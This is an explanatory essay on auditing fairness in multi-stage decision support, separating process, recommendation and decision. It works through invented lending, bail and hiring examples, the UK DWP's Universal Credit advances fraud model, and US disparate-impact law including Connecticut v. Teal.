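# Auditing Fair Process, Fair Recommendation and Fair Decision in Multi-Stage Decision Support

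## Three things that can be called fair

In multi-stage decision support, a case passes through several stages before anyone acts on it. Somebody records the case, a computer system scores it or suggests an action, and a person or an office decides. Banks use such arrangements for loans, courts for bail, and universities and employers for screening applicants. A fairness audit examines whether the arrangement treats people fairly, and the auditor has to decide early what the word "fair" applies to.

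In a loan application, a clerk enters the applicant's income and debts, software estimates how likely she is to repay and displays "approve" or "refuse", and a loan officer grants or refuses the loan. An applicant who is refused could have three different complaints. She could object to the procedure if the clerk typed in the wrong income and the bank gave her no chance to correct it. She could object to the recommendation if the software suggests refusal far more often for people from her part of town than for others who are just as likely to repay. She could object to the decision if the software suggested approval but the officer refused her anyway, as he tends to do with people like her. A bail case can be divided the same way, into how the court gathers and hears the evidence, what the risk tool suggests, and what the judge orders.

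Tajouri and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *Subjective fairness in algorithmic decision-support*, gave these three things separate names. Fair process is the impartiality of the procedures and methods that lead to a decision. Fair recommendation concerns what the decision-support system suggests, and fair decision concerns the final result, so both are about outcomes. They add that a claim of fairness is always about fairness at a particular stage and towards a particular stakeholder, meaning anyone with a role in the process or an interest in its result.

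A decision can be fair to one stakeholder and unfair to another. In lending, Tajouri and Tsoukiàs distinguish the owners of the money (investors and shareholders), the decision-maker who allocates it, the analysts who build the model, the regulators, and the individuals affected by the decision, who usually have the least power. A bank that lends to poor applicants who may be unable to repay could be acting fairly towards those applicants, as a matter of social justice, but unfairly towards its owners, because it puts their bank at risk. (One could add that a loan the borrower cannot repay may not help the borrower much either.) Tajouri and Tsoukiàs do not resolve this conflict and concentrate on the affected individuals.

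Their notion of fair process is also wider than impartiality. They want the process to be explainable, open to challenge, useful to the decision-maker, and legitimate in the eyes of the stakeholders. They also define a version of fairness that depends on whether the affected people accept it. A process can have some of these qualities and lack others. A lottery is impartial but gives a loser no reason for her loss, and a bank can explain in detail a procedure that favours its existing customers. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), a framework still in its theoretical phase, likewise treats procedural fairness and distributive fairness (fairness in who gets what) as separate dimensions of people's judgments. But it has people judge the single decision and the system as a whole, and does not treat the recommendation separately.

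### Where the distinction comes from

The recommendation has its own place in Tajouri and Tsoukiàs's scheme because they come from decision aiding, a field that grew out of operational research and uses formal methods to help people decide. Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, credits Herbert Simon, who studied how real organisations behave, with the idea that a decision is a process and not a single act. Tsoukiàs then describes the help itself as a process between a client, who has a problem, and an analyst, who has methods. The client may or may not be the person who finally decides. Their joint work can yield four products:

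- a representation of the problem situation, including who decides and who will pay for the consequences
- a formulation of the problem
- an evaluation model
- a final recommendation, which translates the model's formal result back into the client's language

The recommendation thus ends the aiding process and is only an input to the decision process. According to Tsoukiàs, it will not be implemented unless the people involved accept it as legitimate.

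This account also explains why comparing recommendations cannot replace examining the process. Tsoukiàs gives the example of a client who wants to buy new buses. The analyst can frame the task as choosing a supplier, a single offer, or a combination of offers, and the framing strongly influences what the client buys. Similarly, if the bank asks its analysts for a system that outputs "approve" or "refuse", it has ruled out a smaller loan or a different interest rate before anyone applies. An auditor who compares only approvals and refusals across groups will not detect that choice.

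In *Social Responsibility of Algorithms*, Tsoukiàs (2020) adopts a definition of a decision as an irreversible allocation of resources to tasks or actions. A system that displays "refuse" on an officer's screen has not yet allocated anything. By this definition, very few systems decide on their own, and those mostly take low-level actions such as steering a vehicle. Systems for credit scoring, court risk scoring, college admissions and job candidate screening produce suggestions. But Tsoukiàs also observes that people rarely contest these suggestions and usually follow them. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs likewise write that "recommendations are often treated as decisions", and they infer that discussions of fair outcomes in these settings are primarily about fair recommendations.

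That inference seems premature. Neither paper measures how often officials depart from the advice, and other research, discussed later, finds that they often do. Even rare departures can turn equal recommendations into unequal decisions. Suppose software recommends approving 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and officers follow it in 190 of the 200 cases, or 95%. If the ten overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) are all refusals of people in one group whom the software recommended approving, that group ends with 40 approvals and the other with 50.

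### From a score to a suggested action

Between the file and the recommendation there is usually a prediction: an estimate about the person, such as a 78% chance of repaying, before anyone proposes to do anything about it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show with a simple loan model why a prediction does not settle the action. Let $p$ be the probability of repayment, $\alpha$ the bank's profit if the customer repays, $\beta$ its loss if she defaults, and $\gamma$ what it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending brings an expected $p\alpha - (1-p)\beta$. A bank that cares only about profit lends when this exceeds $\gamma$, that is, when

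$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

With a profit of 1,000, a loss of 4,000 and an alternative gain of 200, the threshold is 4,200/5,000, or 0.84, so the bank refuses the applicant with a 78% chance of repaying. If the bank raises its interest rate so that the profit becomes 2,000, and people's chances of repaying stay the same, the threshold falls to 4,200/6,000, or 0.70. The bank then approves the same applicant with the same score.

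Scantamburlo and colleagues add that a system which is fair at one threshold need not be fair at another. A small invented example shows how. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and the scores take three values:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.78 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 40 |

At a threshold of 0.84, the system suggests approving 40 people in group A and 20 in group B. At 0.70, it suggests approving 60 in each. The prediction model is the same in both cases. Whoever set the interest rate changed the threshold, and so changed the ratio of suggested approvals from two-to-one to one-to-one, possibly without considering fairness.

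Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe a whole decision system, not a prediction model. A prediction can be accurate or inaccurate, but it affects nobody's life until someone acts on it. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that its scores create discrimination only once judges use them. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think someone can wrong a person just by believing something about her, but the paper sets that debate aside. The model's builders still bear some responsibility, because a decision-maker who wants fair results needs to know how well the scores match real repayment rates within each group, and only the builders can supply that information.

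Their scheme moves directly from prediction to decision. Decision support adds a recommendation step between the two, in which someone applies a rule such as "approve above 0.84" and leaves it to another person to act. The term "recommendation" is used loosely; Tajouri and Tsoukiàs, for example, allow it to be a score. But the distinction has some official backing. Fabbri and Salgado point out in *Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations* that the European Union's AI Act lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as different outputs of an AI system.

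### Who can turn the advice down

In everyday use, "recommendation" also means a video or product that a website suggests to visitors. Fabbri and Salgado separate the meanings by asking who may decide whether to follow the advice and who bears the consequences. In a consumer recommender system, these are the same person. A YouTube user, for example, sees a list of videos and chooses whether to click on one. In decision support they are different people, as when a judge consults a defendant's recidivism score before sentencing. In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone deciding whether to follow it. Their example is from Britain in 2020, when the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams and an algorithm assigned the grades without any mediation by teachers or schools.

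Consumer recommendations and decision support can contain the same advice. Advice about a safe heart rate is a consumer recommendation on a runner's watch, but decision support on a monitor that a surgeon watches while the patient is under anaesthesia.

The test is useful partly because existing labels are unreliable. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs call credit scoring an automated decision-making system, but in the same passage they describe a decision-maker who uses the scores to grant or refuse credit, which is decision support under Fabbri and Salgado's test. A single pipeline can also combine automated decision-making with decision support. If a bank's software rejects everyone below some score and sends the rest to an officer, it makes the decision for the rejected applicants and only advises the officer on the others.

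Job-matching software is a borderline case. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) presents FairAware, a dashboard for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The algorithm is a recommender system because job seekers can choose whether to apply. The dashboard's four fairness metrics use the algorithm's "suggest" or "do not suggest" output for each candidate-vacancy pair. Good values would indicate that the suggestions are fair, but not whether hiring is fair, because employers decide whom to hire.

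### The basic measures

Most audits of outcomes rely on a few group comparisons. One invented set of loan decisions serves for all of them.

| | Reference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approvals | 50 | 36 |
| Approvals of people who would repay | 45 | 30 |

$D=1$ denotes a favourable decision, $Y=1$ denotes a person who is actually qualified (here, one who would repay), and $A$ denotes the group, which is either the reference group $r$ or the comparison group $c$.

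The **selection-rate ratio** divides one group's rate of favourable results by the reference group's rate:

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid A=c)}{P(D=1 \mid A=r)} = \frac{0.36}{0.50} = 0.72.$$

Under the **four-fifths rule**, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The ratio of 0.72 here is below that threshold; 40 approvals in the comparison group would have met it. Because the ratio compares rates of favourable results, it can hide a large difference in refusals. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, although the second group is refused four times as often.

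**Equal opportunity** looks only at qualified people and requires that they receive favourable results at the same rate in every group:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=c) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=r).$$

Here the rates are 30/40 and 45/60, both 0.75, so the condition holds.

The **share of correct cases among those selected** turns the question round and starts from the people who got the loan:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A).$$

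The share is 45/50, or 0.90, in the reference group and 30/36, or about 0.83, in the comparison group. A bank that wanted to equalize it across groups would have failed.

The same 86 approvals therefore satisfy one criterion and fail the others, and fixing one failure can make another worse. The bank would have to approve 14 more applicants from the comparison group to reach 50, but only ten of the group's remaining applicants would repay. The share of correct cases could be at most 40/50, or 0.80, which is further from the reference group's 0.90 than before. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that many such criteria are mathematically incompatible, so someone has to choose among them based on the setting.

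Each of these formulas also applies to recommendations if one replaces $D$ with a variable for what the system suggested. This is convenient but causes confusion. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that some papers write a criterion in terms of the prediction and others write the same criterion in terms of the decision, which assumes that the prediction determines the decision. A ratio of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it describes.

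The table lists how many applicants would repay, including those the bank refused. No real bank knows that, because it sees repayment only from people it lent to (the problem of selective labels). The comparison also covers only the groups the auditor chose. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs imagine an employer who interviews as many women as men but far fewer black women than white women, a disparity that a check by sex alone would miss.

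### How each target can fail alone

A hypothetical bank lets customers at its city branches check their files before the software scores them, but doesn't give customers at its rural branches that chance. This year, the errors in the rural files are too small to change any recommendation. Approval rates match, qualified applicants do equally well in both places, and officers follow the software's recommendations, so all the outcome measures are equal. The procedure still favors city customers, and a rural applicant with a serious error in her file next year will have no way to correct it.

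For the recommendation alone to be unfair, the procedure must be fair and someone must correct the result. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay. The bank applies the same rules to everyone, explains them and hears objections. Its software recommends approving 50 people in one group and 30 in the other, all of whom would repay. The selection-rate ratio is 0.60, and the recommended approval rates among people who would repay are 0.83 and 0.50. Officers then review every recommended refusal in both groups by the same standard and find 20 more people in the second group who would repay, so the bank approves 50 people in each group. The final decisions stay even only as long as the officers keep reviewing that carefully. If the review made those 20 people wait three extra weeks, one might say that the procedure had been unfair to them too.

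Uniform rules can easily lead to uneven results of this sort. Tsoukiàs describes a retailer whose pricing software discounted a stapler in areas with many competing shops. These were the rich neighbourhoods, so people in poor neighbourhoods paid full price, though the retailer may not have intended this. Because the software set prices directly, there was no officer to catch the disparity.

A bail case can have a fair process and fair recommendations but unfair decisions. A risk tool recommends release for 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and all 140 would return to court. Every defendant gets a hearing and written reasons. The court requires judges to detain anyone without a fixed address, and they apply this rule impartially. Among the defendants recommended for release, six in the first group and 22 in the second have no fixed address. Judges therefore release 64 people in the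 first group and 48 in the second, a ratio of 0.75, and detain 28 people who would have returned. If judges had applied the rule only to the second group, the process would also have been unfair.

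## Writing the claim that the audit will test

In the bail example, anyone who called the system fair would have been right about the hearings and the risk tool but wrong about the judges' orders. An auditor can't test a sentence like "the system is fair", because two people could agree on every record and still disagree about whether it was true. For a testable claim, she has to settle the stage, the stakeholder to whom somebody owes fairness, the groups she will compare, the standard, and the period. The claim can then take this form:

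> Between [start] and [end], at [stage], the rate of [result] in [group] was at least [standard] times the rate in [comparison group]. The claim concerns fairness towards [stakeholder].

For a bank, the claim might read, "Between January and June, the software recommended approval for rural applicants at no less than 0.80 times the rate for city applicants. The claim concerns fairness towards applicants." If the auditor replaces "the software recommended approval for" with "officers approved", she needs different records and may get a different answer. Some claims have no comparison group, such as a claim that the bank gave written reasons to every applicant it refused.

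Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures that fit the template. People who have just applied for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can request an advance if they can't pay their bills before the first payment. A machine-learning model refers requests with a high risk of fraud for checks. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is a fairness assessment of requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each characteristic, the department used the group with the most requests as the comparison group. It called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside the range 0.80 to 1.25, which is the four-fifths rule applied in both directions (1.25 is 1/0.80). One claim would be that the model referred non-UK nationals for checks at between 0.80 and 1.25 times the rate for UK nationals. The ratio was 2.27, so that claim is false.

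The choice of comparison group can change the verdict. Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, the model referred those aged 16 to 24 at 1.67 times the rate, which is notable, and those aged 45 to 54 at 1.35 times the rate. If DWP had compared the youngest group with the 45-to-54s, the ratio would have been 1.67/1.35, or 1.24, just inside the range. DWP warns that its comparison group is a reference point and may not have received ideal treatment.

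The period matters because models and cut-offs change. A result for one year does not carry over to a model that the department has since retrained.

### Mapping the stages and their records

To name a stage, the auditor needs a list of the points where a person or system passes a case on, drops it or relabels it. DWP's public record of the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* and published in December 2025, has enough detail for a rough map of these points. The last column lists what an auditor would want from each stage.

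| Stage | Who or what acts | What happens | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Claimant | Enters details and asks for an advance | Details as entered, later corrections, group membership |
| Scoring | Model | Estimates the probability of fraud | Input values, model version, score |
| Referral | Rule that DWP set | Sends high-risk requests to an employee, mixed with control cases | Cut-off, route the case took, reason for the route |
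| Review | DWP employee | Approves or declines the request | What the employee saw, decision, reasons, time taken |
| Aftermath | Claimant and DWP | Claimant may appeal or ask again | Appeals and results, payment date, later evidence of fraud |

The map also has side branches, because DWP's other fraud controls can still stop a request that the model lets through. An auditor who counted every declined request would mix the model's effects with those of the other controls. She therefore needs one case number that follows the request through every stage. She also needs the score recorded when the request was processed, because a retrained model may score the same request differently.

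Missing records limit which claims anyone can test. Universal Credit's equality questions are optional, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered. Too few of the claimants the model marked as high risk had answered, so the only legally protected characteristic DWP tested was age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It could not examine combinations such as older disabled people. Outsiders have even less information, because DWP withheld the scale of the model's use and the description of its training data under a freedom-of-information exemption.

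DWP sends its employees a random sample of low-risk requests to review, along with the high-risk ones. The record of these reviews is unusually useful because, without the sample, employees would review only the requests the model had marked as high-risk, and nobody would find out how much fraud it misses.

### Listing who acts and who is affected

The people on the map often want different things from the same stage. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, sort them into experts inside the organisation, direct recipients of decisions, indirect recipients, and regulators, and suggest asking which error each group most wants to avoid. A defendant does not want a court to mistake him for a likely reoffender. A wrong prediction can also harm his neighbours, who are indirect recipients. In hiring, a candidate who could do the job does not want an employer to reject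 him, and neither does a placement agency that earns a commission on each hire.

Even experts in one organisation can disagree. Nakao and Yokota describe workshops on loan applications in which data scientists wanted information about sensitive attributes such as gender, while loan officers wanted a way to tell them which attributes looked "questionable" as grounds for a loan decision. The data scientists would probably write a claim about rates across groups, and the loan officers would probably write one about which facts the software may use.

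Nakao and Yokota don't list the people who own the resource separately. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs put these owners at the top of their scale of power, and their lending example shows why an auditor shouldn't leave them out. The earlier bank gains 1,000 on a repaid loan, loses 4,000 on a default and could earn 200 elsewhere. Suppose it lowers its cut-off from 0.84 to 0.75 for a poor district, where 100 applicants each have a 78% chance of repaying. The software now recommends approving all of them, and the officers agree. If 78 repay and 22 default, the bank gains 78,000 and loses 88,000. It could have earned 20,000 elsewhere, so its owners are 30,000 worse off.

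Two claims about these 100 recommendations come out differently:

- *Towards applicants:* the software recommended approval in the poor district at no less than 0.80 times the rate in the rest of the city. This is true, since it recommended everyone.
- *Towards owners:* the recommended loans earned at least as much as the bank could have earned elsewhere. This is false. (The comparison here is with another use of the money and not with another group of people.)

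People could disagree about whether the second result is unfair or only a cost. Shareholders would have little to complain about if they had voted for a social lending fund with losses of up to 50,000 a year, but a good deal more if their managers had hidden the scheme. A claim about fairness towards shareholders should therefore use what the bank promised them as its standard.

Hiring has more parties, and they need more measures. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency: 26 employees (ten of them recruiters), nine job seekers and five company representatives. The agency's software compares a job advertisement with a database of more than 160,000 CVs and gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates to contact. Kaya and Bogers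 matched what people wanted to existing measures, including these:

| What people wanted | Who raised it | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlist that reflects the qualified people available | All groups | Conditional demographic parity: equal selection rates among the qualified |
| Good candidates not stuck far down the list | Recruiters and other staff | Skew: a group's share of the top ranks against its share of the pool |
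| More job seekers reached overall | A member of staff | Coverage: the percentage of job seekers whom the system recommends or recruiters contact |
| Small companies served as well as large ones | Sales staff | Company parity: the average number of candidates contacted, by company size |

A list can pass one of these tests and fail another. A list of 20 with eight women satisfies conditional demographic parity if 40% of the qualified candidates are women. If all eight women are in the bottom half, the list is still badly skewed, and a recruiter who stops after ten names will see only men. Company parity could hold even if every company, large or small, received only male candidates.

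Several job seekers also wanted a proper rejection that explained why they had not got the job. None of the measures in the table covers that, because it concerns how the process treats people rather than who is on the list. Kaya and Bogers have not yet calculated the measures on the agency's data, and the views of five company representatives are weak evidence of what companies want.

People who face the decisions may also reject the auditor's standard. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. They looked at features well beyond those that the law protects and matched different measures to different features. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than the ones experts normally use, which are commonly a ratio of at least 80% or a gap of no more than 10 percentage points. Twenty-six people can't set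 the standard for a bank's customers, but an auditor who uses the 80% threshold should record who chose it and why, so that readers don't mistake it for a technical fact.

### Can a recommendation be unfair?

The template assumes that an auditor can judge one stage separately from the rest. Scantamburlo and colleagues would object to a claim about the prediction alone, because they reserve "fair" and "unfair" for whole decision systems. A developer can adjust the training data, or the training itself, to equalize results across groups, but can guarantee those results only if the decision-maker applies a fixed rule to the model's output and considers nothing else. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore hold the decision-maker responsible for the consequences.

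In *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, Kuppler and colleagues (2022) use nearly the opposite vocabulary. They apply "fairness" to the prediction algorithm and "justice" to the rule that allocates loans, places or treatments. They propose a standard of "error fairness", under which no characteristic of a person, observed or unobserved, makes a wrong prediction systematically more likely. An allocation rule is just if it comes close to a well-justified principle, and they consider equality, desert, need and efficiency. In their example, a bank lends to the applicants with the highest predicted chance of repaying, which they treat as just on grounds of desert. If the algorithm underestimates women's chances, the resulting decision is just but unfair.

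Suppose a model gives certain women a 90% chance of repaying when the true figure is 95%, while its estimates for men are accurate. The bank's cut-off is 84%, so the women still get their loans. Kuppler and colleagues would call the prediction unfair. Scantamburlo and colleagues would see no unfairness unless the error affected somebody, for instance if the bank charged higher interest to people with lower scores. Much of this disagreement is about words, since both sides would want the bank to know about the error, but it affects what an auditor can report. Both sides would accept a report that the 90% estimate is inaccurate for these women, but Scantamburlo and colleagues would dispute one that called it unfair.

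Neither scheme treats the recommendation as a separate stage. Kuppler and colleagues concentrate on formal rules that leave officials little discretion, so nobody in their pipeline overrides the rule's output. Their question about justice still applies to decision support, where the allocation rule produces a recommendation instead of a decision. For a bank, "recommend the people most likely to repay" and "recommend the people who most need the money" are different principles, and an auditor who measures only errors will not notice which one the bank chose.

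Narayanan (2025) makes the most sweeping objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a tenuous connection with what happens to people. If fairness is a property of the whole system, auditors cannot assess it from the algorithm alone, because it also depends on the institution, the people it judges and the society around them. One of his examples is Kentucky, which introduced risk scores for bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than judges' own discretion. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this difference in how judges responded to them.

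Narayanan also thinks that comparisons between groups leave out too much. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Even if the rates had been equal, one could still ask whether a court may lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Employers use automated video interviews mostly for low-paid jobs such as retail and call-centre work. Comparing applicants within one system will not show that better-paid workers rarely have to go through it.

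These are strong points against using a metric to judge a whole system, but weaker ones against judging a recommendation on its own, because recommendations can affect people before any official considers their case. One Jobindex employee told Kaya and Bogers that she starts at the top of the list and stops when she has 30 qualified people. The candidates on page two could be just as good, but they won't get the offer, even though no recruiter has considered their applications and turned them down. Scantamburlo and colleagues could reply that leaving someone on page two is itself a decision, and that the decision system includes the ranking. That seems right, but anyone who wants to know why those candidates missed out will still have to examine the ranking.

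If a tool underrates rural applicants, its builders can also correct it for every office at once. Otherwise each officer would have to notice the error and compensate for it, and some won't. Narayanan himself allows for this kind of check, since he and his co-authors have described fairness metrics as "at best diagnostics" that may warn of discrimination in the wider system.

The reply has limits. If officials ignored a tool completely, its skewed recommendations would harm nobody, however bad they looked in an audit. Kentucky also shows that a good result for the recommendation doesn't support a claim about the decision. The auditor can defend a claim about recommendations as long as she makes clear that it covers only recommendations.

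### "A human always decides"

DWP responded to disparities in its machine learning model partly by pointing to a later stage, human review. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP promised to publish such analyses after a parliamentary committee concluded that it had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The 2025 assessment again found disparities, but DWP judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running. It called human review "the ultimate safeguard" and also promised to retrain the model.

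The safeguard should make it hard for the employee who reviews a request to defer to the model, because the employee does not see a risk rating, does not learn that the model sent the request, and receives control cases in the same stream. Foxglove, a campaign group, investigated a DWP system with similar arrangements and concedes in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that after three years it could not prove that the algorithm made any decisions about claims.

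An employee who decides each case impartially does not change which cases the model refers to her. DWP published one ratio comparing how often the model referred each group's requests, and another comparing how often employees declined the referred requests. The chance that a request is both referred and declined is the product of the two rates, so multiplying the ratios estimates the disparity in refusals that followed a referral by the model.

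| Group | Compared with | Referred | Declined, if referred | Referred and declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Human review brought the 45-to-54 group back inside DWP's own range and narrowed the gap for people aged 55 to 65. It barely changed the gap for non-UK nationals, who were still about 2.2 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred and declined. The refusals could be justified if fraud was that much more common among requests in their name, but the figures can't show whether it was. DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an employee declines the request, and it has no independent measure of fraud to compare with the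 employees' judgments.

The review can't undo every effect of a referral either. Non-UK nationals were also at least 2.27 times as likely to go through a review that ended in approval. Referred requests that employees approved had a median delay of one day, while requests that no fraud control stopped typically went through the same day. A day is not long, but people ask for an advance because they are short of money. DWP withheld the scale of referrals, so the total number of people who waited is unknown. But in a letter to MPs in December 2025, DWP said that employees had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million.

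Under DWP's standard, a result is good when a group's two ratios point in the same direction, for example when the model refers a group less often and employees also decline its referred requests less often. Couples pass this test, although employees declined their referred requests only about a quarter as often as those of single claimants. DWP counts the nationality result as inconsistent, although employees declined referred requests from both groups at nearly equal rates. An auditor who required equal shares of correct referrals would reverse both verdicts.

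Later official statements have concerned other stages. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) relies partly on DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That assurance concerns the model's inputs, and it can be true even though the referral ratio is 2.27, because other details of a benefit claim may correlate with nationality. The IMA also concluded that European citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. This can't be checked against the published nationality figures, because they don't separate European citizens from other non-UK nationals.

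In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. The government replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The reply may well be accurate if an employee's review of an advance request does not count as a fraud investigation, but then it omits the stage where DWP had found the disparities. The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, and that staff would again make all the decisions.

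### The running example

An invented hiring case lets us follow one set of applicants through every test. An employer receives applications from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B between January and June. Each applicant fills in a form and can correct it before the deadline. A tool scores the form and recommends "interview" or "do not interview". A recruiter then reads the application alongside the recommendation and decides whether to invite the person. The invitation is the final decision in this audit, which does not cover the interviews themselves.

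Group A is the comparison group. The affected people are the applicants, the recruiters are the decision-makers, and the employer owns the jobs. The employer keeps every version of the form, the tool's score and recommendation, the recruiter's decision and reasons, and the dates of each. It agrees to three claims about fairness towards applicants:

- **Process:** Between January and June, the employer gave every applicant in both groups the same opportunity to correct the form, and recruiters applied the same written criteria to everyone.
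- **Recommendation:** In the same period, the tool recommended interviews for applicants in group B at no less than 0.80 times the rate for group A.
- **Decision:** In the same period, recruiters invited applicants in group B at no less than 0.80 times the rate for group A.

The employer chose 0.80 as a starting point, and the law may demand something else. If the tool recommends 400 people from group A, it must recommend at least 320 from group B for the second claim to hold. The third claim could still fail, because recruiters might follow the tool's advice more often for one group than for the other.

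The employer, for its own part, might also want at least 70% of the people the tool recommends to be able to do the job. To test that, it needs a record of who was qualified, which it can check fairly easily for the people it interviews. To find out whether the tool missed more good candidates in group B than in group A, it would also have to learn something about the people it never invited to interview.

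## Which stage the law puts to the test

The employer in the hiring example chose 0.80 as its standard for both the tool's recommendations and the recruiters' invitations. A court or regulator might examine only one of those stages, or neither. US federal law focuses on the particular step that excludes people, while New York City requires an audit of the tool. European data-protection law can treat a score itself as a decision.

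### A fair total and an unfair test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against job discrimination. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read it as forbidding some neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude one group, even if the employer did not intend this. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court had to decide whether an employer could defend such a practice by pointing to the bottom line, the overall result of the selection process.

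Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as supervisors for almost two years under provisional promotions. To keep the posts, they first had to pass a written test. All four failed, and they sued. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. The appeals court thought the state had also used an affirmative-action programme to secure enough minority supervisors, which the state disputed.

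| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that its process could not have discriminated against Black candidates because it promoted them at 1.7 times the white rate. Five of the nine justices disagreed, relying on a clause in Title VII that forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. Nobody who failed the test could reach the second stage, so the four employees did not benefit from the favorable treatment of Black candidates at that stage or from the promotion of 11 others.

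The majority ruled that a good bottom line neither prevents employees from bringing such a claim nor gives the employer a defence to it. It did not rule that the test was illegal. The case went back to the lower court, where Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the employees were being inconsistent. Nobody had shown that the state intended to discriminate against them personally. They had used group figures to suggest that the test was unfair, so the state should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process, and those figures favoured Black candidates.

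The dissent is persuasive if the claim concerns Black candidates as a group, but the four employees complained that they had lost an opportunity at the first stage. Both points can be true of the same 48 people. Among candidates who passed, the state promoted white people at only 0.40 times the Black rate, so a white candidate might have questioned the second stage, though neither side's argument depended on this.

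The majority ruled on a pass-fail barrier. A recommendation is different if a recruiter can reject it, because an applicant marked "do not interview" may still get an interview. But if recruiters never open those applications, the tool works much like Connecticut's test. An auditor needs to know how often recruiters override the tool to judge how similar the two are.

Poor totals do not prove a case by themselves either. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that relied on the racial make-up of its different jobs. The workers had to identify the practices that caused the imbalance. Congress kept this requirement in 1991, when it wrote disparate impact into the statute. A claim now has three steps:

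1. The worker shows that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

As an exception, the 1991 Act allows a court to treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that records each applicant's score, recommendation and recruiter's decision will find it hard to argue that its stages are inseparable.

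### Components and totals in the Uniform Guidelines

Federal agencies adopted a different approach for choosing which employers to pursue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other agencies set it out in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The employer keeps records by race, sex and ethnic group and first checks whether the whole selection process has an adverse impact. If it does, the employer should examine each component. If it doesn't, the agencies usually won't expect the employer to examine the components, or take action against it over a single one.

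They made exceptions for procedures that help continue a pattern of job assignments caused by past discrimination, and for those, such as some height requirements, that courts or agencies have already found unrelated to similar jobs. They could also ask for figures on individual components in other unusual circumstances.

Starting with the total saves work and catches small disadvantages that build up. Two stages with ratios of 0.85 would each pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio of 0.72 would fail. However, this approach can miss a disadvantage at a single stage. In Connecticut, agencies looking for harm to Black candidates would have stopped at the overall ratio of 1.70 and not examined the test. The majority in *Teal* noted that this approach was only an enforcement policy. The agencies themselves had said that it did not settle the legal question and that rejected applicants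 could still sue.

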